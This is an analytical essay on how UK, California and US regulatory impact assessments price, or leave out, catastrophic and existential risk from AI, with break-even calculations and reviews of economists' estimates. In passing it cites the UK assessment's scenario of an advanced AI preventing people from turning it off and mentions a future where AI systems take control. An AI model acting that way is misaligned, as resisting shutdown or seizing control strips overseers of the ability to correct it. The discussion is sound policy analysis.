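The prison standards show that break-even analysis can at least improve a regulatory analysis. A think tank noticed that the Department of Justice's first version included the costs for lockups and community facilities but not the benefits, and the department corrected this. The department also raised the values it placed on preventing abuse after public comments. In the first version, the standards had to reduce abuse by 2.06 to 3.13 percent to break even. In the final version, they had to reduce it by 0.7 to 1.4 percent across prisons, jails and juvenile facilities together. The department did not respond to the lower figures by adopting stricter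 standards.

The rear-visibility rule provides even less evidence, because Congress had passed a law in 2007 ordering the department to improve drivers' rear view. The final rule (Federal Register, 2014) cites this law. A break-even analysis might have affected how strict the rule was, but the department could not have used one to avoid issuing a rule.

A better test would be to give some officials a description of an unpriced effect, give others the same description with a break-even figure, and compare their decisions. Nobody appears to have tried this with the officials who approve regulations.

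## Official analyses of AI rules: is catastrophic harm left out?

In March 2023 the UK government published a plan for regulating AI, along with an analysis that put the plan's value to society at minus £351.1 million. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation Impact Assessment* (2023) describes how advanced AI might drive humanity extinct, but its estimate does not account for that risk.

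### How the UK reached minus £351.1 million

The department compared three policies with doing nothing. Under option 1, existing regulators would follow voluntary principles such as fairness and transparency. Option 2 would give them a legal duty to consider those principles and set up central staff to coordinate them and watch for new risks. Option 3 would create a dedicated AI regulator and copy the European Commission's April 2021 draft of the EU's AI Act. The table gives the discounted totals over ten years in 2019 prices, and the department's rating of how far each option would reduce harm.

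| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct costs to business | £158.4m | £255.4m | £7,181.4m |
| Costs to government | £45.0m | £131.6m | £385.3m |
| Priced benefits | £35.9m | £35.9m | £56.7m |
| Net total | −£167.6m | −£351.1m | −£7,510.1m |
| Reduction in AI risks and harms | Low | Medium | High |

Firms would spend £201.9 million on compliance under option 2, more than half of the option's cost. Option 2 would place no new legal obligations on them, so the department had to guess how they would react. It assumed that 80 percent of the UK's roughly 3,300 AI companies and 10 percent of the 432,000 businesses that use AI would take some action. It also assumed that each AI company would spend a tenth of what the EU's rules would cost it. Next to each of these figures, the department wrote "No evidence to support this estimate." Changing the tenth to a fifth would lower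 the total to about minus £553 million.

The £35.9 million benefit comes almost entirely from the assumption that regulation will make people trust AI a little more, so that they buy more of it and AI companies earn more. Experts guessed that trust would rise by 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The department multiplied this by 40 percent, for the share of perceived risk that AI regulation affects, and by 0.12, for the link between perceived risk and buying, a figure from research on online shopping. It then multiplied the result by the industry's revenue of £11.2 billion and a profit margin of 10 percent, which gives £2.7 million in extra profit for 2023. Extra data sharing added £0.1 million.

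The only benefit counted in the total is higher profits for AI companies. The department did not put a monetary value on any reduction in harm to the people AI systems affect, although reducing that harm was a large part of the reason for regulating.

### Where extinction appears

The department discusses extinction in its account of why markets fail. It says many experts expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can solve problems in any field requiring human-level intelligence. Someone might program such a system to do something devastating, or the system might find a destructive way to reach a harmless goal, for example by preventing people from turning it off. A footnote defines existential risks as those that "could lead to human extinction or civilisational collapse." The department concludes that it would be prudent to build the capacity to regulate these risks.

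But its list of the benefits of regulation does not mention AGI. The list includes "reduced AI risks and harms" as a benefit to consumers, and the worked example is discrimination at work.

That example comes from Frontier Economics' *Evidence to Support the Analysis of Impacts for AI Governance* (2023), which the government commissioned. The consultancy found it impossible to estimate how much harm regulation would prevent, because AI can cause harm in so many ways, often opaque ones. It did find cost estimates for some harms, including £127 billion for workplace discrimination in the UK. It reasoned that if AI caused 1 percent of that discrimination and regulation prevented a tenth of AI's share, the benefit would be about £100 million.

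The department reprinted this calculation but left it out of the total. It could not tell what period the £127 billion covered, because the original report was no longer online. If the £100 million is an annual benefit, ten years of it would be worth roughly £860 million after discounting, which would turn the total of minus £351.1 million into a clear gain.

The 1 percent and the tenth are guesses, which is a fair reason to leave the result out. But the department included guesses about how firms would behave that also had no evidence behind them. UK departments had to report what a regulation would cost business each year, so officials needed some figure for compliance. They were under no similar pressure to produce one for harm, which may explain the difference in treatment.

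Frontier Economics warned that it was "tempting to only look at the quantitative analysis" and conclude that AI regulation brings only costs. Its study mentions existential risk only in a footnote about a 2017 warning from Elon Musk. The firm excluded autonomous weapons from the research because of "their high level of sensitivity," not for the usual reasons of missing data or disputed prices.

Still, leaving out extinction may not have distorted the total for option 2 by much, because a regulation's benefits include only the reduction in risk that it causes. Option 2 placed no obligations on the companies that might build AGI. Its main contribution would have been officials who monitor new risks and later recommend laws, and the value of their work depends on whether a later government would act on their advice. The omission matters more for a policy that directly restricts dangerous systems,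 and the department did not analyze one aimed at AGI.

### What the government chose

The government preferred option 2 even though its total was £183.5 million worse than option 1's. Officials also scored each option against three aims: growth, public trust and global leadership in AI. They judged that coordinating regulators and moving from a "low" to a "medium" reduction in harm were worth the extra cost.

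Option 3 scores £7,159 million worse than option 2, or about £830 million a year. On these figures, a minister who chooses option 2 over option 3 is assuming that going from "medium" to "high" harm reduction, together with option 3's other unpriced advantages and drawbacks, is worth less than about £12 a year per person in the UK. That assumption may well be right, but the department never stated it, and a reader who sees only "medium" and "high" can't easily judge it.

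The department also gave more weight to uncertainty about costs than to uncertainty about harm. The cost of option 3 changed a great deal when the department varied the number of firms that would have to comply, and it treated the risk of even higher costs as a reason to reject the option. It credited option 3 with reducing risks significantly, but it did not treat the possibility that AI would do more harm than expected as a reason to favor the option.

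The government planned to start without the legal duty on regulators, and never to impose it if the voluntary version worked. Apart from the central monitoring, this made the policy much closer to option 1 than the name "option 2" suggests. The assessment was a consultation draft, and the department promised better estimates in a final version.

### The EU's draft law at British prices

The UK's cost estimate for its third option is also an estimate for the EU's draft AI Act. The draft sorted AI systems by use. It banned a few uses, such as scoring citizens' trustworthiness, and allowed others, such as marking exams, only after checks on data quality, documentation and human oversight. Most systems faced only a voluntary code.

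The department took its compliance costs from a study that supported the European Commission's 2021 impact assessment. Converted to pounds, these were about £37,000 for each high-risk system and £3,000 for each system that only had to be transparent with users. The department applied such costs to all UK AI companies and 40 percent of the firms that use AI, to get a compliance total of £6.7 billion. It also assumed that the law would ban 3.2 percent of AI systems, and estimated that these bans and business closures would together cost £483.7 million in lost profits.

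The department estimated that the EU's approach would bring £56.7 million in benefits, again from greater trust, so the costs were more than 130 times the benefits. As with EPA's first figures for mercury, a ratio like that makes a law look absurd, even though it mainly reflects which benefits the analysts could price.

A better measure of harm might still have left catastrophe out of the analysis. The draft's categories covered particular uses of AI, and an AGI that could do almost anything does not fit neatly into any of them. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology made a similar criticism, noting that the Commission wrote the draft before the release of ChatGPT and had not designed it for the issues such systems raise. Its figures apply to that draft, not to the law the EU later adopted.

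### California's large positive total

California's analysis of its AI rules has the same gap as the UK's, but its total has the opposite sign. In 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) proposed requiring businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a home or a job, to tell those people beforehand and let them opt out. State law required the agency to assess the proposal's economic impact.

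CPPA (2024) estimated direct benefits to businesses averaging almost $19 billion a year over ten years, all from reduced cybercrime. The agency also expected consumers to gain more control over their personal information and suffer less discrimination, but said it could not find the information to quantify these benefits reliably, so it described them in words.

Automated decisions have little to do with cybercrime. The California Department of Finance (2024) lists five parts to the proposal, one of which required businesses to carry out cybersecurity audits. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) reports first-year costs for the four parts that had one, with $2.0 billion for the audits, $835 million for the rules on automated decisions, $369 million for updates to existing privacy regulations and $207 million for risk assessments. The rules on automated decisions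 made up about a quarter of the total. The proposal as a whole had an enormous reported gain, but if the agency had proposed these rules alone, its analysis would have shown a first-year cost of $835 million and probably no priced benefit.

In *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, a memo for the California Chamber of Commerce, Genest and Williams (2024) predicted that the proposal would instead cause a substantial net loss in both the short and the long term. CalChamber (2025) said the estimated benefits rested on an arithmetical error and speculative assumptions, and pointed to the agency's own forecast that job losses would peak at 126,000 in 2030.

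The agency significantly narrowed the rules in May 2025, and its board approved them five to none that July, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025). IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that the projected ten-year cost fell from $10 billion to $4.8 billion, and that the projected benefit was $282 billion, still mostly from less crime. If officials had relied only on the total, they would have had no reason to weaken rules that seemed to return many times their cost. Businesses must comply with the part on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to CPPA's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025).

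These rules concern ordinary commercial decisions, so there is little reason for their analysis to estimate catastrophic risk. But they show that a missing benefit is as easy to overlook when the total is positive as when it is negative. The $282 billion includes nothing for the consumers whom the rules on automated decisions were meant to benefit. If the crime estimate were later refuted, those rules would have costs but no quantified benefits.

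#### How firm are the costs?

The cost figures are also uncertain, and Rinehart thinks California's are too low. For each AI provision, the state's economists averaged three scenarios, in which a quarter, half or all of the 52,326 businesses covered by California's privacy law would have to comply. He would assume that all of them do. He also doubts that small firms can do the work in-house at the wages the state used, since the state assumed $56.40 an hour for risk assessments and a cybersecurity consultant charges about $148.

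But his ten-year totals are hard to reconcile with the official figures. He uses the state's numbers to put the cost of the rules on automated decisions at $18 billion to $28 billion. Those numbers are $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year, which add up to only about $2 billion to $3 billion before discounting, or about a ninth of his total.

### A US reporting rule measured in hours

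A federal proposal under President Biden dealt more directly with frontier AI, the most capable general models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies with models or computing clusters above certain technical thresholds to report to it every quarter and answer follow-up questions within 30 days.

The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies would have to report, spending a total of 5,000 hours a year. Rinehart notes that it did not convert the hours into dollars. At $100 an hour, roughly what California assumed for lawyers, the hours would cost $500,000 a year. Trade associations called 5,000 hours far too low, and one technology executive put the cost at $570,000 to $815,500 a year for each company. Even at the top of that range, 15 companies would pay about $12 million a year.

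That is far below the $100 million a year at which US agencies must produce a full analysis. The threshold covers benefits as well as costs, so a rule that prevented even a small chance of catastrophe might exceed it, but the agency would have to put a value on the prevention to show this. An agency can therefore skip the full analysis for a low-cost rule with a large unpriced benefit, even though that analysis would have asked officials to describe the benefit. This is not necessarily bad for the rule, since the agency does not have to justify a total.

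### The innovation that never happens

Opponents of AI regulation complain that official analyses leave out the largest cost, lost innovation. Because AI can be used in almost any industry, this loss could include a drug that no one discovers or a factory that never becomes more productive. Opponents add that regulation may also protect the large companies it is meant to restrain, because they can afford compliance departments and new companies often can't.

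The official documents partly support this complaint. Frontier Economics did not model the effect of regulation on research and development, and warned that its figures might therefore understate the damage. It also left out the wider loss of productivity if workers moved from AI companies to less productive ones. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology did not put a monetary value on the useful AI systems that regulation might keep from consumers. It rated that loss "high" for option 3, the same rating it gave the reduction in harm.

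The two ratings do not cancel out, because the department warned that ratings can't be compared across categories. A "high" loss of useful products could be worth ten times as much as a "high" reduction in harm, or a tenth. The total included the profits that companies would lose from bans and closures, which are at least part of the cost of removing AI systems from the market, but it included none of the harm those systems would have done.

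People who make the innovation argument often compare Europe with the US, but that comparison can't establish how much any AI rule would cost. The seven largest American technology companies are worth about 20 times as much as the seven largest in the EU, and critics blame much of the gap on regulation. But the US also has a single large market, deeper pools of investment and a long head start. The gap also existed before the AI Act, so it is even weaker evidence about the effects of that law.

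The argument is more persuasive for a rule that delays every powerful model than for one that requires a few companies to file reports. Delay could lead to deaths if AI would have produced cures sooner, and it could save lives if more time prevented a disaster. Both effects could be enormous, and an analysis that counts only compliance costs omits them.

### Decisions that nobody has to analyze

All these documents exist because a government proposed to act. *Catastrophic Risk Review* (Livermore 2022) argues that US cost-benefit analysis has neglected catastrophes mainly because a decision not to regulate does not trigger an analysis. OIRA reviews what agencies send it and has little say over what they work on. An agency has to justify a costly rule on AI, but it usually does not have to justify ignoring AI.

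The UK's assessment includes a "do nothing" option, but this doesn't capture the risk of doing nothing. The option is the baseline for measuring the others, so its net total is zero by definition, and would be zero even if doing nothing meant a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. The risk could enter the sum only as a benefit of another option that reduced it, and the department did not put a monetary value on that benefit.

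Livermore gives three reasons why agencies will tend to overlook catastrophic risks. Often nobody has clear legal responsibility for them, and he says advanced AI has no equivalent of the EPA. Elections reward politicians for helping current voters, while most of the people a global catastrophe would harm live abroad or have not been born. People reason badly about small probabilities. An asteroid strike with a one-in-a-million chance each year is easy to dismiss, although over 50,000 years the chance rises to about 5 percent.

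The asteroid is a poor model for AI, because the danger from AI changes as the technology improves and could arrive within a politician's career. Livermore also concedes that psychology can have the opposite effect, since people overestimate vivid or frightening dangers, and films have made some catastrophes very vivid. His point about responsibility fits AI best, because someone worried about AGI may have no obvious agency to petition. A citizen who wants tighter limits on air pollution can petition EPA and sue if it refuses, though courts rarely overrule such a refusal.

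Repealing a regulation that is already in force requires an analysis, but abandoning a policy before it becomes a regulation does not. When EPA repealed its limits on mercury, critics therefore had documents to dispute. In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, which the reporting rule for advanced models was meant to help carry out. Executive Order 12866 requires analyses of agencies' regulations, not of a president's own orders, so nobody had to estimate what the country might lose without the policy.

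#### Would a review by OIRA help?

Livermore proposes that OIRA lead a government-wide review of catastrophic risks. Agencies and the public would suggest risks and responses, and OIRA would look for measures whose benefits justified their costs, including regulations, research funding and new laws. He cites two precedents. Under President George W. Bush, OIRA sent about a dozen public letters urging agencies to act, including one urging the Food and Drug Administration to require labels for trans fat. Under President Obama, agencies searched their existing rules for improvements and found several hundred, with promised savings of billions of dollars.

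He admits that neither effort had overwhelming results and that both may have distracted agencies from better work. A review of AI would be harder than either. The danger of trans fat was well documented, whereas OIRA would have to judge AI measures without knowing how likely a catastrophe was or how much each measure would reduce that likelihood. Livermore thinks the main obstacles are institutional, and says that useful steps against almost every kind of catastrophic risk would already pass a cost-benefit test. That is plausible for cheap measures such as quarterly reports, but the result for a rule that delayed powerful models would depend almost entirely on those unknown probabilities. Some economists have tried to address this gap with models and break-even calculations.

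OIRA also answers to the president. An administration that wanted to avoid regulating AI could decline to hold the review, or use it to conclude that no action was needed. A review that reached that conclusion would still give outsiders written reasons to challenge, which they don't have when the government is silent.

### How often does an analysis stop a US rule?

If a US agency proposed a rule on frontier AI, an unquantified effect would probably not be enough to stop it. Agencies withdraw about 6 percent of the rules they send to OIRA, many of them for other reasons, such as politics, and OIRA formally returns fewer than 1 percent. Many analyses contain too little detail for OIRA to judge how strict a rule should be, and some agencies write them after deciding on the rule.

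Courts have usually been forgiving too. Agencies lose around 30 percent of the challenges to their rules, but most challenges are decided on grounds other than the substance of the cost-benefit analysis. A rule requiring AI companies to report on their models would resemble the CFTC's rule for investment funds, which the D.C. Circuit upheld in 2013 even though the agency had described the rule's benefit only in words.

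Even in mid-2024, these figures were only partly reassuring, because they leave out rules that agencies drop before submitting them. They also cover all federal rules, and nobody knows how well they predict the treatment of a rule whose main benefit is preventing something that has never happened.

The outlook for such a rule has since worsened. In June 2024, the Supreme Court ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of unclear statutes, which matters for AI because most of the statutes an agency might use predate the technology. The Texas ruling against the FTC's merger rule is another bad sign, because an agency would defend a reporting requirement for AI companies in much the same way, and those companies could try to sue in the same court.

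The cost-only regulatory budget of January 2025 is a further obstacle, because it would count the hours companies spend complying but not a lower chance of catastrophe. A similar budget in President Trump's first term had a modest effect. Officials told GAO that eight of the nine deregulatory actions it examined would probably have gone ahead without the budget, though the Coast Guard set aside 13 projects, including some on the safety of fishing vessels. The current budget requires ten repeals for each new rule, up from two under the earlier one, so it could discourage more proposals before anyone analyzes them.

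## What happens when AI catastrophe is given a number

Suppose a US agency proposed a rule on frontier AI that would cost $10 billion, and decided to include the chance of catastrophe in its total. At $10 million for each of 330 million people, the death of everyone in the country would be a loss of $3,300 trillion, more than 100 times what the US economy produces in a year. Dividing the rule's cost by that loss gives the break-even point:

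$10 billion ÷ ($10 million × 330 million) ≈ 0.000003

The rule is worth its cost if it cuts the chance of everyone dying by about 3 in a million. Each person would in effect pay $30 for that cut, and the value of a statistical life describes small trades of this kind. The table shows how the total changes under other assumptions about the rule's effect.

| Cut in the chance of everyone dying | Value of the cut | Net total |
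|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $3.3 trillion | +$3.29 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $33 billion | +$23 billion |
| 1 in a million | $3.3 billion | −$6.7 billion |
| 1 in 10 million | $330 million | −$9.7 billion |

An AI catastrophe that had no weight in the total when it was unquantified can, once given a number, outweigh everything else an agency might count, such as paperwork or fraud. But the rule passes easily if it cuts the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000 and fails if it cuts it by 1 in a million, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could distinguish between the two.

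Even a total built around $3,300 trillion treats some effects as zero. The example counts only Americans, and it gives no value to people who would never be born or to avoiding a future in which AI systems take control and leave everyone alive. It also assumes that either everyone dies or nobody does, that losing everyone at once is as bad as the same number of separate deaths, and that the rule has no side effects, such as delaying a cure.

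### A package of precautions

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley made a fuller calculation that covers nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They take most of their probabilities from the philosopher Toby Ord, who put the risk over a century at 10 percent for AI, 3 percent for engineered pandemics and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. The combined risk is about 17 percent, or 1.85 percent a decade if the risk is constant. An American would then have roughly a 1 percent chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a road accident.

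Shulman and Thornley propose a package that includes better vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, arms control and research on AI safety. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over ten years and to cut the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points. Such a catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of fewer than 9 billion people, so each American's risk of dying in one falls by at least five ninths of 0.1 percentage points. That saves about 181,500 American lives on average. The table gives the value of those lives using their cautious inputs and the ones they consider more reasonable.

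| | Cautious inputs | More reasonable inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in the chance of catastrophe | 0.1 points | 0.5 points |
| Value of a statistical life | $7 million | $11.8 million |
| Yearly discount rate | 7% | 3% |
| Discounted benefit | $646 billion | $8.05 trillion |
| Benefit per dollar of cost | $1.60 | $20 |

The assumed 0.1-point reduction in risk matters most, and Shulman and Thornley defend it with a thought experiment. They ask the reader to imagine a huge number of worlds like ours and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. That may be right, but it restates the estimate more than it supports it. On the cautious inputs, the package breaks even at a reduction of about 0.06 points, so its costs would exceed its benefits if it achieved only half the assumed reduction.

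The AI measures are also a small part of the package. Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for them, out of about $320 billion in itemized costs. Most of the money goes to pandemics, where their argument is stronger. One estimate put the cost of Covid-19 to the US at $16 trillion, so the country could spend up to $32 billion a year to cut the yearly chance of another such pandemic by 0.2 percentage points. Pandemics that severe have happened about once a century, so defending that spending doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event, as it does for AI. On the cautious inputs, the $10 billion for AI would break even if it cut the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. A reduction that small is plausible, but it would be nearly impossible to check.

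They also concede that their AI probabilities are the most speculative of the three. Ord published his 10 percent estimate in 2020, when he thought human-level AI had only an even chance of arriving by 2120.

Their calculation leaves out deaths abroad, disasters that kill fewer than 5 billion people, and a loss of human control in which most people survive. Each omission makes the package look worse than it is. They also deliberately leave out the value of a long human future. They argue that a government that treated the loss of all future generations as overwhelming would have to impose extreme costs on people alive today for minuscule cuts in risk, and that voters would not accept this. At standard prices and on the cautious inputs, a measure that cost $1 trillion and cut the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the US alone, although a group of countries might reasonably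 share the bill.

### How much would be the right amount?

Shulman and Thornley ask whether one package passes a cost-benefit test. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates the best level of spending on AI risk alone. He begins with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent. Many experts think AI is at least that dangerous.

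If s is the share of income that goes to reducing the risk, Jones's condition for the best share is:

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life

For a rough answer, he assumes that the risk is 1 percent and that spending 1 percent more lowers it by 0.01 percent of its level, which makes effectiveness 0.01. A life worth $10 million is about 180 times the $56,000 an average American consumes in a year. Multiplying 0.01 by 0.01 by 180 gives 0.018, or about 1.8 percent of GDP.

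Jones's full model produces larger figures. It assumes a 1 percent risk over about ten years, and that spending could remove at most half of that risk, with an entire year's GDP removing a quarter of it. Under those assumptions, the best amount to spend is 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. When Jones drew the inputs at random from wide ranges, the average was above 8 percent. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) quotes him as saying, "I can't tell you exactly what the right number is," and reports that even 1 percent of GDP is more than $310 billion a year.

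The best share of the economy to spend on safety depends heavily on the risk. At a risk of 0.5 percent, with the other inputs unchanged, it falls to 8.3 percent. Solving Jones's equation for lower values gives a share of zero at a risk of about 0.24 percent, because even the first dollar then buys too little safety to be worth spending. Two people whose risk estimates differ by a factor of four could therefore disagree about whether to spend nothing or nearly a sixth of the economy. The 8 percent average does not resolve that disagreement, because Jones chose the ranges himself. He also sets the value of future generations at zero in his main results, and his model has no outcome between survival and extinction.

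The weakest input is effectiveness, since nobody knows how much AI safety a year's GDP would buy. Break-even analysis exposes the same gap. RAND, a US research organization, says an October 2025 report examines what must be true for the benefits of preventing or responding to AI risks to justify the costs. A break-even study posted for debate on the discussion site Society Speaks (2026) examines whether a major national investment in research on trustworthy AI could be justified under various assumptions about risks, benefits and costs. For a program costing a total of $100 billion, the arithmetic from the start of this section gives a break-even point of about 1 in 33,000. Somebody still has to judge whether the research would achieve that. The same is true of cheaper legal measures, such as the disclosure programs and legal protections for researchers suggested in *Legal and Policy Approaches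 to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026).

#### When the number favors taking the risk

Quantifying catastrophe does not always favor caution. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asked what chance of killing everyone would be worth accepting for AI that raised economic growth to 10 percent a year. As people get richer, extra income benefits them less and they value their lives more, so growth alone may be a poor reason to take the risk. But Jones later summarized the paper as finding that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers the death rate.

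In a simplified case, a person has 40 years left to live and cares only about expected years of life. If AI would double that to 80, this person should accept up to a 50 percent chance of immediate death, because half of 80 is 40. Most parents would find that a strange trade because their children and grandchildren would also die or never be born, which the calculation ignores.

Some conclusions hold whatever the probability of catastrophe. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026) models an AI lab that divides its computing power among developing better AI, safety research and serving customers. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75 percent, moving computing power from customers to safety research early on cuts it to 51 percent. If the chance is 25 percent, the same move cuts it to 14 percent. The point at which it becomes better to take the computing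 power from customers than from developing better AI is the same in both cases. This would help a regulator that had already decided to demand more safety research and was choosing who should give up computing power. It would not help much in deciding whether to act at all, since the 75 and 25 percent are assumptions, far above the 1 percent in Jones's main case.

### Do these probabilities mean anything?

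The economists John Kay and Mervyn King would reject every probability in these studies. *Catastrophic Risk, Uncertainty, and Agency Analysis* (Phillips-Robins 2022) quotes their view that giving probabilities to nuclear annihilation or "our subjection to robots" misleads everyone, and that people can "talk only in terms of stories" about such events. It also quotes the philosopher Jon Elster, who observed that a political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but nobody would dream of acting on it.

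Phillips-Robins answers that officials cannot avoid the question. People who insist that nobody can estimate the chance of terrorists striking the New York subway tomorrow still go to work, so they must think the chance is very small. A government that does nothing about AI is also making a bet. He adds a standard argument from decision theory, that someone whose probabilities are inconsistent will accept bets that lose money whatever happens. For example, someone might pay 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if a catastrophe happens and another 60 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. They would spend $1.20 and get back only $1 in either case.

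A person who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1 in 10 and a person who puts it at 1 in a million can both avoid sure losses if each is consistent, so the betting argument does not show which estimate is right. The argument about unavoidable choices is sound, but it yields only a limit, as Cropper's argument about prices did. An official who rejects the $10 billion rule on cost-benefit grounds is acting as if it would cut the risk by less than 3 in a million, but may have no basis for believing this.

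Expert surveys provide some basis for estimating the risk, though a poor one. According to Jones, a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers found a median estimate of existential risk of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the exact question. An estimate this sensitive to wording can't be treated as a measurement, but a cheap rule may not need a reliable estimate. If the risk is 5 percent, the $10 billion rule breaks even by removing about one part in 16,500 of it. If the risk is only 1 in 10,000, the rule has to remove 3 percent of it, which is still a small share. A $1 trillion rule would need to remove 0.6 percent of a 5 percent risk, but even if it eliminated a 1 in 10,000 risk, it would not break even. Kay and King's objection is therefore much stronger against an expensive rule than against a cheap one.

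People who distrust probabilities sometimes use the precautionary principle instead, one version of which is to choose the policy with the least bad worst case. Phillips-Robins objects that this rule would block a heart drug likely to save thousands of lives if there were a 0.001 percent chance that trials had missed a serious long-term danger. For AI, the rule may not identify a best policy, since AI might cure terrible diseases or destroy humanity, and no policy rules out every disaster.

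He drafted an amendment to Circular A-4 that would require agencies both to estimate the probability of a catastrophe and to explain in words why a policy makes sense. A separate executive order would require agencies to report each year on the catastrophic risks in their field, with expert estimates and proposals for action. Critics could at least challenge the written reasons. Kay and King also want a convincing story, so the remaining dispute is over whether adding the number helps. It helps if officials compare it with a break-even point and then ask where it came from, but does harm if they copy it into the total and read no further, as quantification fixation suggests some would.

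### Why the total is unstable

When a loss is very large, a small error in its probability causes a large error in the total. In the opening example, changing the estimated risk reduction by one in a million changes the total by $3.3 billion. An analyst may estimate a rule's compliance costs to the nearest million dollars, but choosing between two guesses about the risk reduction can change the total by far more.

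Uncertainty about the size of disasters makes this worse. Pandemics, wars and stock prices have what statisticians call fat tails, meaning that extreme cases are much more common than a bell curve implies, unlike human heights, which cluster around an average and never reach 9 feet. Phillips-Robins notes that the best month for large US stocks between 1871 and 2021 brought a gain of 50.3 percent, when a bell curve would have predicted a best month of about 16 percent.

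Suppose a disaster costing $1 billion has a 1 percent chance of happening this year, and each disaster ten times as costly is a fifth as likely. The $1 billion disaster adds $10 million to the expected loss, the $10 billion disaster adds $20 million, the $100 billion disaster adds $40 million, and the $1 trillion disaster adds $80 million. Because each larger disaster adds more than the one before, the total depends mainly on the largest disaster the analyst includes. The economist Martin Weitzman showed that under certain assumptions about climate change the expected loss becomes infinite, which would imply spending nearly all of GDP to avoid it.

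Nobody believes that answer. Extinction sets an upper limit on the loss, but the total then depends on the value the analyst gives to extinction. Judge Richard Posner's minimum estimate for the whole human race was $600 trillion. The $3,300 trillion in the opening example is more than five times as much and covers only Americans.

Counting another remote risk can also turn the total from positive to negative. Opponents of the $10 billion rule could argue that it would give the lead in AI to a less careful country, and that this has a 4 in a million chance of causing the same catastrophe. If supporters claim the rule cuts the risk by 5 in a million, the net cut is 1 in a million, and its costs exceed its benefits. The result depends on the difference between two probabilities that nobody can measure, and each side has an incentive to keep adding remote possibilities.

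Phillips-Robins suggests treating enormous claims with extra suspicion. A claim that a program will save ten lives may well be true, but a claim that it will save billions often reflects an error in the analysis. Under some methods of updating beliefs, a larger promised benefit should even lower a policy's expected value, because the claim's credibility falls faster than the benefit grows. This suspicion is a sensible defense against unfounded claims, but officials who applied it carelessly would also dismiss a true warning of catastrophe, so he wants them to examine the reasons behind the claim.

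### Writing the scenario before pricing it

All these calculations start from a disaster that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue that this is the deeper problem with AI, because nobody has thought of many of the possible harms. Analysts cannot assign probabilities to those harms. People also tend to judge future dangers by the worst they have seen, a habit the researchers call the Lucretius problem. An estimate built only from past AI disasters puts the expected loss from a new kind of disaster at zero.

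One proposal uses two separate groups. The first writes detailed scenarios, including what causes the disaster and what might limit it. The second, made up of insurance underwriters, estimates how likely each scenario is and how much it would cost. Decision-makers see the combined results, and the process repeats. In the simplest version of the calculation, the expected yearly loss is the expected number of disasters per year multiplied by their average cost. A disaster that happens once in 50 years and costs $200 billion would add $4 billion to the expected yearly loss.

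The US government already requires insurers to estimate their losses from hypothetical terrorist attacks. A 2024 request described a car bomb at a particular street corner in Atlanta, including the amounts of explosive and radioactive cesium, the wind speed and the neighborhoods downwind. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don’t Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, calls on the government to run the same exercise for the most severe AI risks.

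The Atlanta exercise shows that insurers can price a disaster that has never happened, at least if someone describes it precisely. But it covers only what the bomb would cost if it went off, not how likely the attack is, and for AI the likelihood is the harder half of the problem. Insurers also know what buildings and medical care cost, whereas no policy pays out for human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. The method looks most useful for disasters that would frighten a government but leave insurers in business.

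Detailed stories can also mislead, because people often judge a specific chain of events more likely than a vague one, although every added detail makes it less likely. Carpenter and colleagues think that separating the writers from the underwriters would help, and that putting alarming stories into a structured form could temper both pessimism and complacency. Their evidence is a mathematical model in which the process does better than relying on past events alone. A trial with real underwriters would be more convincing, especially if two groups worked separately on the same scenarios and reached similar numbers.

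### Do measurable AI harms crowd out the rest?

If quantified harms attract more attention, AI harms that people can already price, such as losses from cyberattacks, should get more attention than catastrophe. California's analysis fits this prediction because it priced cybercrime but not discrimination, although this provides little evidence about catastrophe.

Jackson (2026), in the RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, complains that much of the strategic thinking about AI has focused on extinction or radical abundance. He is more concerned with the cases in between, where AI agents leak data, erase a company's code or disrupt services. In earlier work with David Frelinger, he set out scenarios costing from millions of dollars to billions or more. Each would fall well short of a national catastrophe, but enough of them could wipe out much of the benefit of AI. On his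 account, unquantified catastrophes have been drawing attention away from moderate losses that analysts could estimate.

Catastrophe could be prominent in books and speeches and still be absent from the tables that agencies publish. Its absence from the tables is well documented. The UK's 2023 assessment described extinction but left it out of the total, and Phillips-Robins wrote in 2022 that no public regulatory analysis had tried to value the regulation of hostile or misaligned AI. Experiments have also shown that ordinary readers lean toward whatever has a number. But no study described here shows an official rejecting or weakening an AI rule because catastrophe had no number. That is a prediction based on the cases involving hotels, mercury and wetlands. The fear that an invented probability will lead officials to adopt a bad rule is also still a prediction.

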